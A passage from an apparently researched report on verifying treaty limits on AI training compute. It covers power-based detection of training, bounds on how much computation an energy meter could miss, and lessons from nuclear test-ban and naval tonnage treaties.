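Training is recognisable mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of each step, which it doesn't do during inference. The chip briefly draws less power during the update, probably because memory speed limits the work. The probe doesn't need to be especially fast to detect this dip. Accuracy stayed above 92% as the researchers cut the sampling rate in stages to 38,000 readings per second.

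They also recorded 680 traces of training that they had disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on only the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, and at least 98% after they added a special rule. In the cases they list, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

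All the traces came from one chip, and the inference in them consisted only of reading prompts. A real service also generates text, which loads the chip differently. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to new recordings from the same model of chip. The one trained without examples of disguised training missed one hidden run entirely. The one trained with such examples caught that run but also flagged every stretch of permitted prompt reading as training. An inspector couldn't have known beforehand which of these errors to expect.

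Kimpson's detector, from November 2026, is trained only on permitted work. It caught nearly all of the hidden training, but an alarm doesn't show what the chip was doing. The detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and training runs that discarded all their corrections to the model set it off as reliably as real ones.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but its false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of permitted inference, so although the detector raised no alarms during it, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour for each chip.

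A reference for permitted work recorded on a single day also became outdated quickly. In a rough check, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors would need to record each service over several days, under supervision, and do the same for any service the operator added later. The test used a model of 168 million parameters on one GPU, so it is hard to say how this would work at a site that runs many large models.

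### Identifying training from a site's power supply

Fitting a probe to every chip would require a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) examines whether one meter on a site's power supply could detect training instead. In a large run, the chips all calculate and then exchange corrections at the same time, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a link becomes congested, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

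No measurements from a real site were available, so the power readings came from a computer model. The training part of the model comes from published research on how AI sites affect the stability of power grids. The inference part was built for the study and hasn't been compared with measurements.

In five-minute stretches of this simulated power, the method detected at least 96% of training that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

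The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding the run. Seven left it detectable in at least three-quarters of the five-minute stretches, while the eighth hid it in 73% of them. But a real run lasts much longer, and over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

In a small experiment with a model of 30 million parameters, a developer using the most effective hiding strategy needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, which nobody has tested, 10²⁴ hidden operations would achieve about as much as 5 × 10²³ unhidden ones.

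The method detects a rhythm in power draw, and other work can have a similar one. The researchers simulated five loads that involved no completed training, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three classifiers more elaborate than this method labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Large batches of evaluations or prompt reading might produce the same false alarm at an honest site. Operators may also install equipment that smooths their power draw to help the grid. That would weaken the rhythm at the site's supply, so inspectors would need another meter closer to the chips.

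### From one chip to a facility

| Test | Source of the readings | Readings per second | Estimates operations | Identifies training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two V100s | The chips' own sensors | 2 | Yes, with a median error of 10 to 15% | Not tested |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200's cable | 10 million | No | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Probe on one H200's cable | 200,000 | No | Flags any undeclared work |
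| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | 20 | No | At least 96%, if not hidden |

None of these tests both detected the training and measured it. The two H200 detectors are designed not to use the signal's strength, and their probe can't sense a steady current, so it can't measure energy. A site meter could record both energy and the rhythm of the power draw, but its energy reading would include everything on the site.

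Separating training from other energy use matters at a large site because a single run can be a small share of the total. At 1 kilowatt per chip, a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. A run of 10²⁴ operations at 50% utilisation takes 561,000 chip-hours, or about 0.56 gigawatt-hours, which is 0.6% of that total. If inspectors estimated operations from the whole site's energy, a 10% error would equal about 15 such runs.

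If a detector first identified which chips were training and when, inspectors could apply the estimator to those hours only, and a 10% error would be 10% of the training run's operations. This seems the most promising way to combine the two kinds of test, but nobody has tried it. It would work worst when training and inference share a chip, because one power reading then covers both.

Training should be easier to detect in larger runs. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4%, since a lone chip doesn't exchange data with others. When many chips train in step, their combined power swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the rhythm should therefore be about 100 times larger relative to those fluctuations than with one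 chip.

One site meter would also raise far fewer false alarms than 10,000 probes. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute interval comes to about three a day. However, the simulations covered only runs that drew at least a fifth of the site's computing power. At the site above, that would be 2,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. The same number of operations would take 100 chips 234 days, and it is unclear whether the meter would detect such a run.

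Estimating operations from power probably gets harder at larger sites. A site meter's reading includes overhead, and the chips may be of several types and use different number formats, each with its own energy per operation. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of chips and months of readings, but an error in the assumed energy per operation would make the estimate too high or too low for the whole run, because all the chips in a run do similar work with the same settings. A dishonest operator could try to make that error as large as possible, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much computation this could hide in the worst case.

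## How much computation an energy meter can miss

Nvidia's A100 can perform between 1.8 × 10²⁰ and 4.6 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour, depending on what it is calculating. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026; latest version 18 November) uses measurements of this spread to calculate how much undeclared computing a perfectly accurate meter could miss.

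### One energy total, many operation counts

The researchers had an A100 multiply 2,048-by-2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, so they could divide the chip's energy use by that number to get the energy per operation. Across 60 combinations of number format, data and memory placement, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25.

| What varies | Largest effect on energy per operation | Basis |
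|---|---|---|
| Number format, INT8 to FP32 | 13.5 times | Measured |
| Values of the data | 1.88 times | Measured |
| Where the data sits in memory | 1.04 times | Measured |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times | Estimated from published physics |

The number format matters most, because a chip moves and switches fewer bits when it multiplies short numbers. The data matters because circuits use energy when a bit changes between 0 and 1, and some data causes more of these changes. Memory placement had little effect in this test, since a large matrix multiplication performs many operations on each number it fetches. It would probably matter more when a model generates text, which requires far more fetching per operation.

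Clock speed affects the energy per operation indirectly, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers could not measure this effect because the cluster's administrators did not let them set the clock speed. They assumed that voltage can vary by 10% in either direction, which means the highest energy per operation is (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5, times the lowest.

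A power meter shows none of these four things. They vary much less in ordinary training, which is why a formula using power alone had a median error of only 13% on honest V100 runs. But the operator chooses all four, so an inspector who suspects the operator can't assume they have their usual values.

The meter also responds to hardware operations, so even a perfect conversion from energy would not give the number of model operations.

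### The energy an inspector has to concede

The paper starts by assuming, in the inspector's favour, that nobody can falsify the meter's readings and that the inspector has already confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared number format. The inspector then only has to determine whether the chip did anything else.

Knowing the number format helps a lot, because the energy per operation for FP16 ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. But an honest run could still have used 2.19 picojoules per operation throughout, so the inspector can't object to an energy total that high. If the declared work actually used 1.10 picojoules per operation, the rest of that energy could have gone into hidden work.

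Overhead adds to this. The chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts when it was doing no arithmetic, depending on what it had just been doing. The researchers widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error, which gives 59.8 to 101.0 watts. The energy the inspector has to concede is therefore:

conceded energy = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per operation) + (highest − lowest overhead)

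Dividing it by the energy that one hidden operation needs gives the first limit on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ conceded energy ÷ cheapest energy per hidden operation

The hidden operation that added the least energy in the tests was in INT8, at 0.51 picojoules. This is lower than the 0.786 picojoules above because the chip draws its idle power whether or not it does extra work.

Time sets a second limit, since the chip can do hidden work only when it isn't doing declared work. The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and twice that, 624 trillion, in INT8. If the declared work used a share *h* of the chip's 16-bit capacity, it took at least that share of the time. Hidden INT8 work in the remaining time could equal at most 2 × (1 − *h*) times the 16-bit capacity.

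The energy limit can use the same unit. Its first part is the uncertainty about the declared work:

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 for each unit of declared work

The second part is the 41.2-watt range in overhead, divided by the power that hidden work would need to fill the whole 16-bit capacity:

41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

Both limits apply, so the bound, which the paper calls β, is the smaller of the two:

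β = the smaller of (2.14 × *h* + 0.26) and 2 × (1 − *h*)

As declared work increases, more energy but less time is available for hidden work. The most hidden work is possible at *h* = 0.42, where the energy and time limits are equal. An A100 whose declared work used 42% of its 16-bit capacity could in theory have done hidden work equal to another 116% of that capacity, and the meter reading would still be consistent with the declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations are in INT8, which runs twice as fast as 16-bit.

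If an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, the true total would then be about 3.8 times the declared one. This is worse than the factor of two an inspector would face when counting the chip-hours of a 16-bit run and assuming 50% utilisation.

The next table compares the two limits at different levels of declared work. All the figures are multiples of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

| Declared work | Hidden work that time allows | Hidden work that energy allows | Bound |
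|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.22 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.97 | 0.40 |

In this calculation, the meter adds nothing once the declared work passes 42% of capacity, because an inspector who knows the number and type of chips can already calculate the time limit. The meter is most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle, where it cuts possible hidden work from 2.00 to 0.26. Large training runs typically use about 40% of capacity, close to the level above which the meter adds nothing.

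### What the adversarial tests reached

A real chip may not be able to reach this upper bound. The bound assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and that the chip always runs at its advertised peak speed. The A100 in the tests reached only 247 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 308 trillion in INT8. With those speeds in the formula, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91.

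The researchers also ran adversarial tests on a second A100. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, they added hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run, which made the true total 2.9 times the declared one. The formula's upper bound on hidden work at that level of declared work is 72% of capacity, so the test reached a little over half of the bound.

The most a meter can miss in this setting is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is firmer because researchers hid that much computation in an experiment, although the hidden operations were a test load and did not train a model.

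### From 1.16 to 0.059

Inspectors would usually have other evidence besides a meter reading. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how the worst-case amount of missed computation falls as they add each new piece of evidence to what they already have.

The last column of the table gives the time each figure would imply for 10,000 A100s if the bound for one chip applied to every chip at a site. The paper does not claim that it does, so these times are only a guide to scale.

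| Evidence or assumption added | Worst case | Basis | Time to hide 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and checked number format | 1.16 | Energy ranges measured; check on the declared work assumed | 3 days |
| Clock speed and memory placement | No figure | Nobody can yet obtain a trustworthy clock reading | |
| Declared work run again | 0.34 | Difference between machines assumed; needs the clock reading | 11 days |
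| Realistic hidden work | 0.071 | Energy measured for two examples; assumed to hold for hidden work | 52 days |
| Narrower overhead range | 0.059 | Range measured; assumes a chip that is never cold | 63 days |

Running the declared work again, as compute accounting already requires, would show the inspector how much energy it needs, so the inspector would no longer have to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Some uncertainty would remain because the inspector's machine is not the operator's. The researchers assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, based on three more A100s whose measurements agreed with the first to within 2 to 3%. For chips from different manufacturers they suggest 0.2 picojoules, which raises the result from 0.34 to 0.54.

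This step depends on knowing the clock speed. If the operator could have run the declared work at a different clock speed and voltage, the inspector's measurement might not apply to it, and the worst case would go back up to about 1. To establish the clock speed, the chip could sign its own clock readings, the site could fix the speed by policy, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the frequency from the chip's radio emissions. According to the paper, none of these methods is ready to use. All three figures below 1.16 depend on the clock reading, so an inspector can't obtain any of them today.

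The largest reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work uses realistic data. The original bound uses 0.51 picojoules per operation, a figure for data that produces no useful result. To get a more realistic figure, the researchers converted one layer of a trained language model to INT8 and ran it on real text. The two versions they tested needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much, so the same conceded energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

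This figure may not be a reliable minimum. It is higher than the 2.19 picojoules of the most energy-intensive plain FP16 multiplication in the main test, which suggests that better software could reduce it. If the hidden work needed half as much energy, the 0.071 would double to 0.14. The test also seems to have covered only the prediction step and not the corrections that make up two-thirds of training. The researchers describe it as a case study, not a general minimum for useful work.

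A busy chip can't have the low idle power of a cold one, so the final step narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of what remains, and a trusted direct reading of it would bring the worst case down to 0.030.

The researchers also consider the case where the inspector can assume that the hidden work is in FP16. The worst case is then 0.66 with the meter and the format check, or 0.23 if the inspector also reruns the declared work. They defend this assumption by arguing that nobody could pre-train a frontier model in INT8. That may be true of the A100, which has no FP8 or FP4 arithmetic. But the argument wouldn't hold for newer chips, since DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8 and Nvidia now trains in FP4.

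Even the lowest figures in the table leave room for a serious violation at a large site. At 0.059, an operator with 10,000 A100s could hide 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about two months. Hiding 10²⁵ operations would take about 21 months, so the meter would be more useful with a higher limit.

### One chip model and no bound for a site

All the measurements come from A100s on one cluster. Newer chips support more number formats, so the energy per operation probably varies more on them. The formula would still apply, but it would need new measurements.

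The energy readings came from a counter on the chip, and Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on this model. An inspector would use a meter on the power cable, which also records power conversion losses and some of the energy used for cooling. That would widen the overhead range and raise the bound. The bound would rise further if operators could set the chip's clock speed, because the main test included little variation in speed, with the researchers' chip staying within 3% of one value throughout.

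The paper gives no bound for a whole facility. An operator with thousands of chips can choose which chips do the declared work, how heavily each is loaded and which number formats they use. Multiplying the single-chip bound by the number of chips ignores those choices, so the true figure for a site could be higher or lower. This is the most important gap for a treaty, because inspectors would meter sites and racks rather than single chips.

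The bound ignores how power changes over time, which may provide more information. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, and some of the combinations that the bound allows may be impossible to run. Kimpson and colleagues use the timing of power changes to detect training, but they would need the total energy to tell how large a run was. They too regard total energy as a weak limit on the amount of computing.

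### What happens to a limit in megawatt-hours

If the treaty's limit were in megawatt-hours, inspectors wouldn't have to convert energy to operations. They would only have to meter the energy and work out how much of it went into training. But the same limit would allow more computation each year as chips became more efficient.

*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a fixed energy limit would allow 5.4 times as many operations after five years and 29 times as many after ten. To keep the number of operations constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by 29% every year.

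The same page also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years for efficiency, which implies growth of 29% a year, not 40%. At 40%, efficiency would double in about 2.1 years. At 29%, a fixed energy limit would allow 3.6 times as many operations after five years. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, the dataset behind these trends, covers more than 180 accelerators and relies on manufacturers' data sheets, so it describes peak performance rather than what chips achieve in training runs.

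A training run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s in 16-bit numbers uses about 560 megawatt-hours, at 50% utilisation and 1 kilowatt of site power per chip. The table shows how many operations the same energy would allow on other chips. It assumes that utilisation and the site's percentage overhead stay the same and that each chip draws its rated power in every number format.

| Chip | Format | Rated power | Energy per operation at peak speed | Operations allowed by 560 MWh |
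|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | FP16 | 300 W | 2.4 pJ | 3 × 10²³ |
| A100 (2020) | FP16 | 400 W | 1.3 pJ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| H100 (2022) | FP16 | 700 W | 0.71 pJ | 10²⁴ |
| H100 (2022) | FP8 | 700 W | 0.35 pJ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 (2024) | FP16 | 1,200 W | 0.48 pJ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 (2024) | FP4 | 1,200 W | 0.12 pJ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |

The H100's figure agrees with Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which gives up to 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per second per watt. At 16-bit precision, the energy per operation fell by a factor of five from the V100 to the B200. Switching to FP4 raises that factor to 20 at peak speed.

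These gains are smaller than the growth in computation per chip-hour. A B200 in FP4 is 80 times as fast as a V100 but draws only four times as much power. A limit in megawatt-hours would therefore loosen more slowly than one in unweighted accelerator-hours, which is a modest advantage.

How much training a limit in megawatt-hours allows also depends on where the meter is, because a site meter includes overhead. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the accelerators' share of an AI data centre's power at about 40%. If that share held at the H100 site above, each chip would account for 1.75 kilowatts instead of 1, and the same run of 10²⁴ operations would use 980 megawatt-hours instead of 560.

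Better cooling would also let a site do more computing within the same energy limit. Engineers measure a site's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers. NVIDIA claims that PUE falls from 1.25 with its Blackwell systems to 1.1 with the newer Vera Rubin, which would cut the total energy for the same computing by 12%. Metering the racks instead of the whole site would avoid this problem.

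### Whose chips use more energy

Efficiency also differs between countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and can supply 170 megawatts to its computers. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. An H100's own 700 watts, multiplied by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network, comes to 1.2 kilowatts. (The factor of 1.74 is one that Epoch AI uses for some other types of server, so the comparison is rough.)

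If these estimates are right, Huawei's chips need about 1.7 times as much energy as H100s for the same peak capacity. An equal limit in megawatt-hours, unlike one in operations, would then allow China considerably less training than the United States, and the difference would be larger if the United States used newer Nvidia chips. China would have a good reason to reject an equal energy limit or ask for a higher one.

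### Meters, satellites and permits

Energy's great advantage is that an inspector can measure it with a sealed meter, without relying on the declarant's chips or software. Hiding energy use from the meter requires another source of power, which is becoming a practical concern. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how companies that can't get a grid connection quickly enough have turned to on-site gas turbines. A meter at the grid connection would not record any of the power from those turbines.

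Energy is also the only one of the four candidate units that outsiders can estimate without entering the site, at least roughly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how. Analysts look for the cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and their fans, and use a statistical model to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw:

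power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

The analysts compare the result with other records where they can. Permits for backup generators often list each generator's capacity, and grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. For a Google building in Nebraska, the cooling model gave 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

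Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Huawei site, that range is about 120 to 240 megawatts. Some errors are much larger. When the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and Epoch AI says it may miss sites below 100 megawatts. Its database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. Most of the sites are in the United States, where more permits are public.

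These estimates give a site's maximum power draw, not its actual use. At full power for a year, the Huawei site's computers would use about 1,500 gigawatt-hours. A run of 10²⁴ operations on its chips might use 1 or 2 gigawatt-hours, far less than the error in the estimate. Satellite images can help inspectors find undeclared sites and check whether a declared site is as small as its owner says, but they can't be used to measure a training run. A state could also use them to check a rival's declaration before inspectors had access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that several organisations already do similar work, including one company that sells its analysis.

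The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their annual energy use. These reports cover a whole site, so they don't separate training from other work, unlike the AI Act's energy figures, which are for individual models.

The 500-kilowatt threshold is also high for a treaty with a low limit. A site with 400 H100s, at 1.2 kilowatts each, would draw 480 kilowatts and be exempt, but it could complete a 16-bit run of 10²⁴ operations in about two months at 50% utilisation. The directive also exempts data centres of any size that are used only for defence and civil protection, so a treaty that relied on the same reports would have no figures for those sites.

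## Explosive yield and warship tonnage in earlier treaties

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Neither side could directly observe the explosive energy, or yield, of the other's tests, so each inferred it from vibrations in the ground. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by weight, which is easier to observe than yield, but its drafters had to define which weight they meant.

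The kiloton originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but measurements of that energy vary, so American scientists fixed the unit at 10¹² calories. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union might still have differed slightly over which part of an explosion's energy to count.

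### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists estimate yield mainly from P waves, the first waves to reach a distant station. They measure the height of the wave, correct it for distance and take the logarithm to get a magnitude. One extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as high. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula:

magnitude = constant + slope × log₁₀(yield)

The constant and slope have to come from explosions of known yield. For the United States, those were mostly its own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara.

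The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much more of a seismic wave's energy than the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a seismic magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher in Kazakhstan.

That offset greatly changes the estimated yield. For Shagan River, the part of the Soviet site used for large tests, *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives a constant of 4.48 and a slope of 0.79. A 150-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of 6.2. If the Nevada formula had the same slope and a constant 0.35 lower, an analyst who used it would estimate the test's yield at about 415 kilotons, nearly three times the true value.

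American analysts subtracted a correction, but they had to estimate its size indirectly, for example by comparing P waves with surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock. As the evidence improved, the US government increased the correction several times in the decade before 1988.

### The accusations against the Soviet Union

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. About 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the same method put about the same number of American tests over the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will appear slightly larger.

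The accusation depended heavily on the correction for geology. With a correction of 0.35 magnitude units, P-wave estimates for the six largest Kazakhstan tests of 1976 to 1986 ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. With a correction of 0.25 and the Shagan River slope, the average would have been 204. A change of 0.1 in the correction was therefore enough to make tests near the limit look like a clear breach. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on the failure to account properly for the two sites' geology.

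Some critics also pointed to a marked rise in the size of the largest Kazakhstan tests about two years after the signing, which they took to mean that the Soviets had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. But the Soviets may have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from their Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya. Statistical studies found the whole series of tests consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

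The dispute helped to delay ratification. Both countries had announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, according to FAS, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet tests. The original protocol would have reduced those doubts by requiring the countries to exchange geological data and information on two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, but it would take effect only after ratification. It also gave neither country a way to check the yields the other reported, so many experts questioned how useful the data would be.

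### Measuring on the other side's test site

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure one explosion at the other's test site. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) describes its purpose as reaching agreement on verification so that both countries could ratify the treaty. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

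The United States wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable and shortens the part that still carries a signal. Equipment at the surface records the changing length, which is used to calculate the shock wave's speed and, from that, the size of the explosion.

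The distances have to be accurate because the shock wave's radius grows slowly with yield. By the formula used for CORRTEX, doubling the yield increases the radius at a given moment by only about 13%. A one-metre error in the cable's position changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

The table lists the Office of Technology Assessment's error figures for each method. A factor of 2 means that the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. The office does not give a confidence level for the radiochemical figure.

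| Method | Stated error | Range around an estimate of 150 kilotons | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as commonly quoted | Factor of 2 | 75 to 300 | None |
| Seismic, several wave types combined | Factor of 1.5 to 1.6 | 100 to 225 at a factor of 1.5 | None |
| Seismic, after calibration of the site | Factor of 1.3 | 115 to 195 | A few explosions measured on site |
| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons | Factor of 1.3 | 115 to 195 | Staff and equipment at every test |
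| Radiochemical analysis of debris | Factor of about 1.1 | 136 to 165 | Test site, and perhaps details of the weapon |

Combining several types of wave reduces random error but can't remove an error that affects every estimate in the same way, such as a wrong correction for geology. Calibration can remove most of that error. Even one explosion of known yield would help determine the constant in the formula, which would improve estimates for earlier tests as well as later ones. The office said that a government that had been cheating would have been unlikely to offer to let the United States calibrate its test site.

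In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion of September 1988 from seismic waves, using calibration curves derived before the test. In 1989, Soviet scientists published yields for some earlier Shagan River tests. Adding those yields to the data hardly changed the corrected American formula for the site, so the formula had apparently been about right.

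The White House, by contrast, argued in a September statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive" and that the Soviet Union should accept its routine use. The method was more intrusive than this suggests, because foreign staff would have to spend about ten weeks at the site for each test, and the host would have to limit the size and layout of its equipment for the reading to be valid. The cable could also pick up an electromagnetic pulse that revealed details of the weapon, so engineers designed the recorder not to measure it. The office thought that a few CORRTEX measurements could calibrate the site, after which distant seismic stations would be just as accurate.

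The governments adopted both approaches. They agreed on new protocols in June 1990, and the treaty took effect on 11 December, more than 16 years after the signing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists seismic monitoring and hydrodynamic measurement, which includes CORRTEX, among the verification methods. Both methods applied to tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Arms Control Association also lists on-site inspections.

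### Warships without their fuel

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships and battlecruisers to 35,000 tons each, most aircraft carriers to 27,000 and other warships to 10,000. It also capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and carriers. The official British text, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), defines the unit as *standard displacement*. This is the weight of the finished ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition, food and drinking water, but "without fuel or reserve feed water", the spare water for its boilers.

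The exclusion was meant to be fair to navies that sailed long distances. A navy that had to cross the Pacific needed far more fuel than one that stayed in the Mediterranean, and if fuel had counted, its ships would have had less weight left for guns and armour. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, considers the definition a useful compromise, although no ship was ever in the condition it describes. The excluded weight was substantial. Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers had a standard displacement of about 11,600 tons but weighed about 15,000 fully loaded.

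The London treaty of 1930 applied the same definition to all surface warships (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), and the London treaty of 1936 repeated it (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Submarines had a separate definition that also left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

The 1922 treaty had no inspection clause. Each country had to tell the others the standard displacement and main dimensions of its new battleships and carriers, and the others had to take those figures on trust.

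### Designing around the limits and declaring too little

Navies used the treaty's definitions to their advantage almost at once. The treaty allowed existing ships up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack. The United States applied this allowance to *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two carriers it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. It listed each at 33,000 tons, the special limit for such conversions, although they displaced about 36,000. This reading of the clause was debatable, but the United States did not hide it.

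The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards a navy's tonnage limit. Japan planned the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to avoid the limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by counting carriers of any size.

The 1930 treaty also divided cruisers into two categories by whether their guns exceeded 155 millimetres in calibre. Japan gave its four Mogami-class cruisers guns of exactly that calibre. From 1939, when the treaty limits no longer applied, it replaced those guns with 203-millimetre ones. Like the chips that Nvidia designed to fit under US export thresholds, these ships complied with the wording of the rule while keeping much of the capability it was meant to restrict.

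A simpler way to evade the tonnage limit was to declare a false weight. Japan reported the Mogami class at 8,500 tons per ship, but the true standard displacement was about 11,000. Naval Gazing calls these ships probably the worst violators of the limit.

| Ships | Declared standard displacement | Approximate actual figure | Actual ÷ declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 tons, before the claimed allowance | 36,000 tons | 1.09 |
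| Myōkō class | 10,000 tons | 11,600 tons | 1.16 |
| Mogami class | 8,500 tons | 11,000 tons | 1.29 |

Ships often turn out heavier than their designers expect, so excess weight does not prove that a navy intended to cheat. But Japan could have corrected its figures once the ships were finished. The 1930 treaty capped Japan's total cruiser tonnage, and the four Mogami-class ships together weighed about 10,000 tons more than declared, which is more than the declared weight of one such ship.

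A foreign observer could in principle have checked *Mogami*'s declared tonnage by how low the ship floated. An extra 2,500 tons on a hull of its length and beam would lower it by a little under a metre. But a full load of fuel could lower it even more, so the observer would also have needed to know how full the tanks were. Leaving fuel out of the definition of tonnage made the limit fairer, but it also made a false declaration harder to prove from outside.

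### How far the comparison with computing goes

An inspector who wants to convert energy to operations must also calibrate the conversion on the declaring party's equipment. The test-ban case suggests doing this before ratification, since the two governments lost years waiting for data that they would release only after ratification. But a calibration may not stay accurate as long for a data centre as for a test site. A data centre's operator replaces its chips every few years and can change their clock speed, number format and data at any time, while the rock under a test site stays the same for decades and the country testing there can't adjust it before each explosion.

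The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a country couldn't exploit random error in seismic estimates, because it couldn't know in advance whether the estimate for a test would be too high or too low. If the country repeatedly tested above the limit, at least one test would probably look like a clear violation. In computing, much of the error comes from things the operator knows and the inspector doesn't, such as utilisation, so the operator can often predict which way an estimate will be wrong, which could help it cheat.

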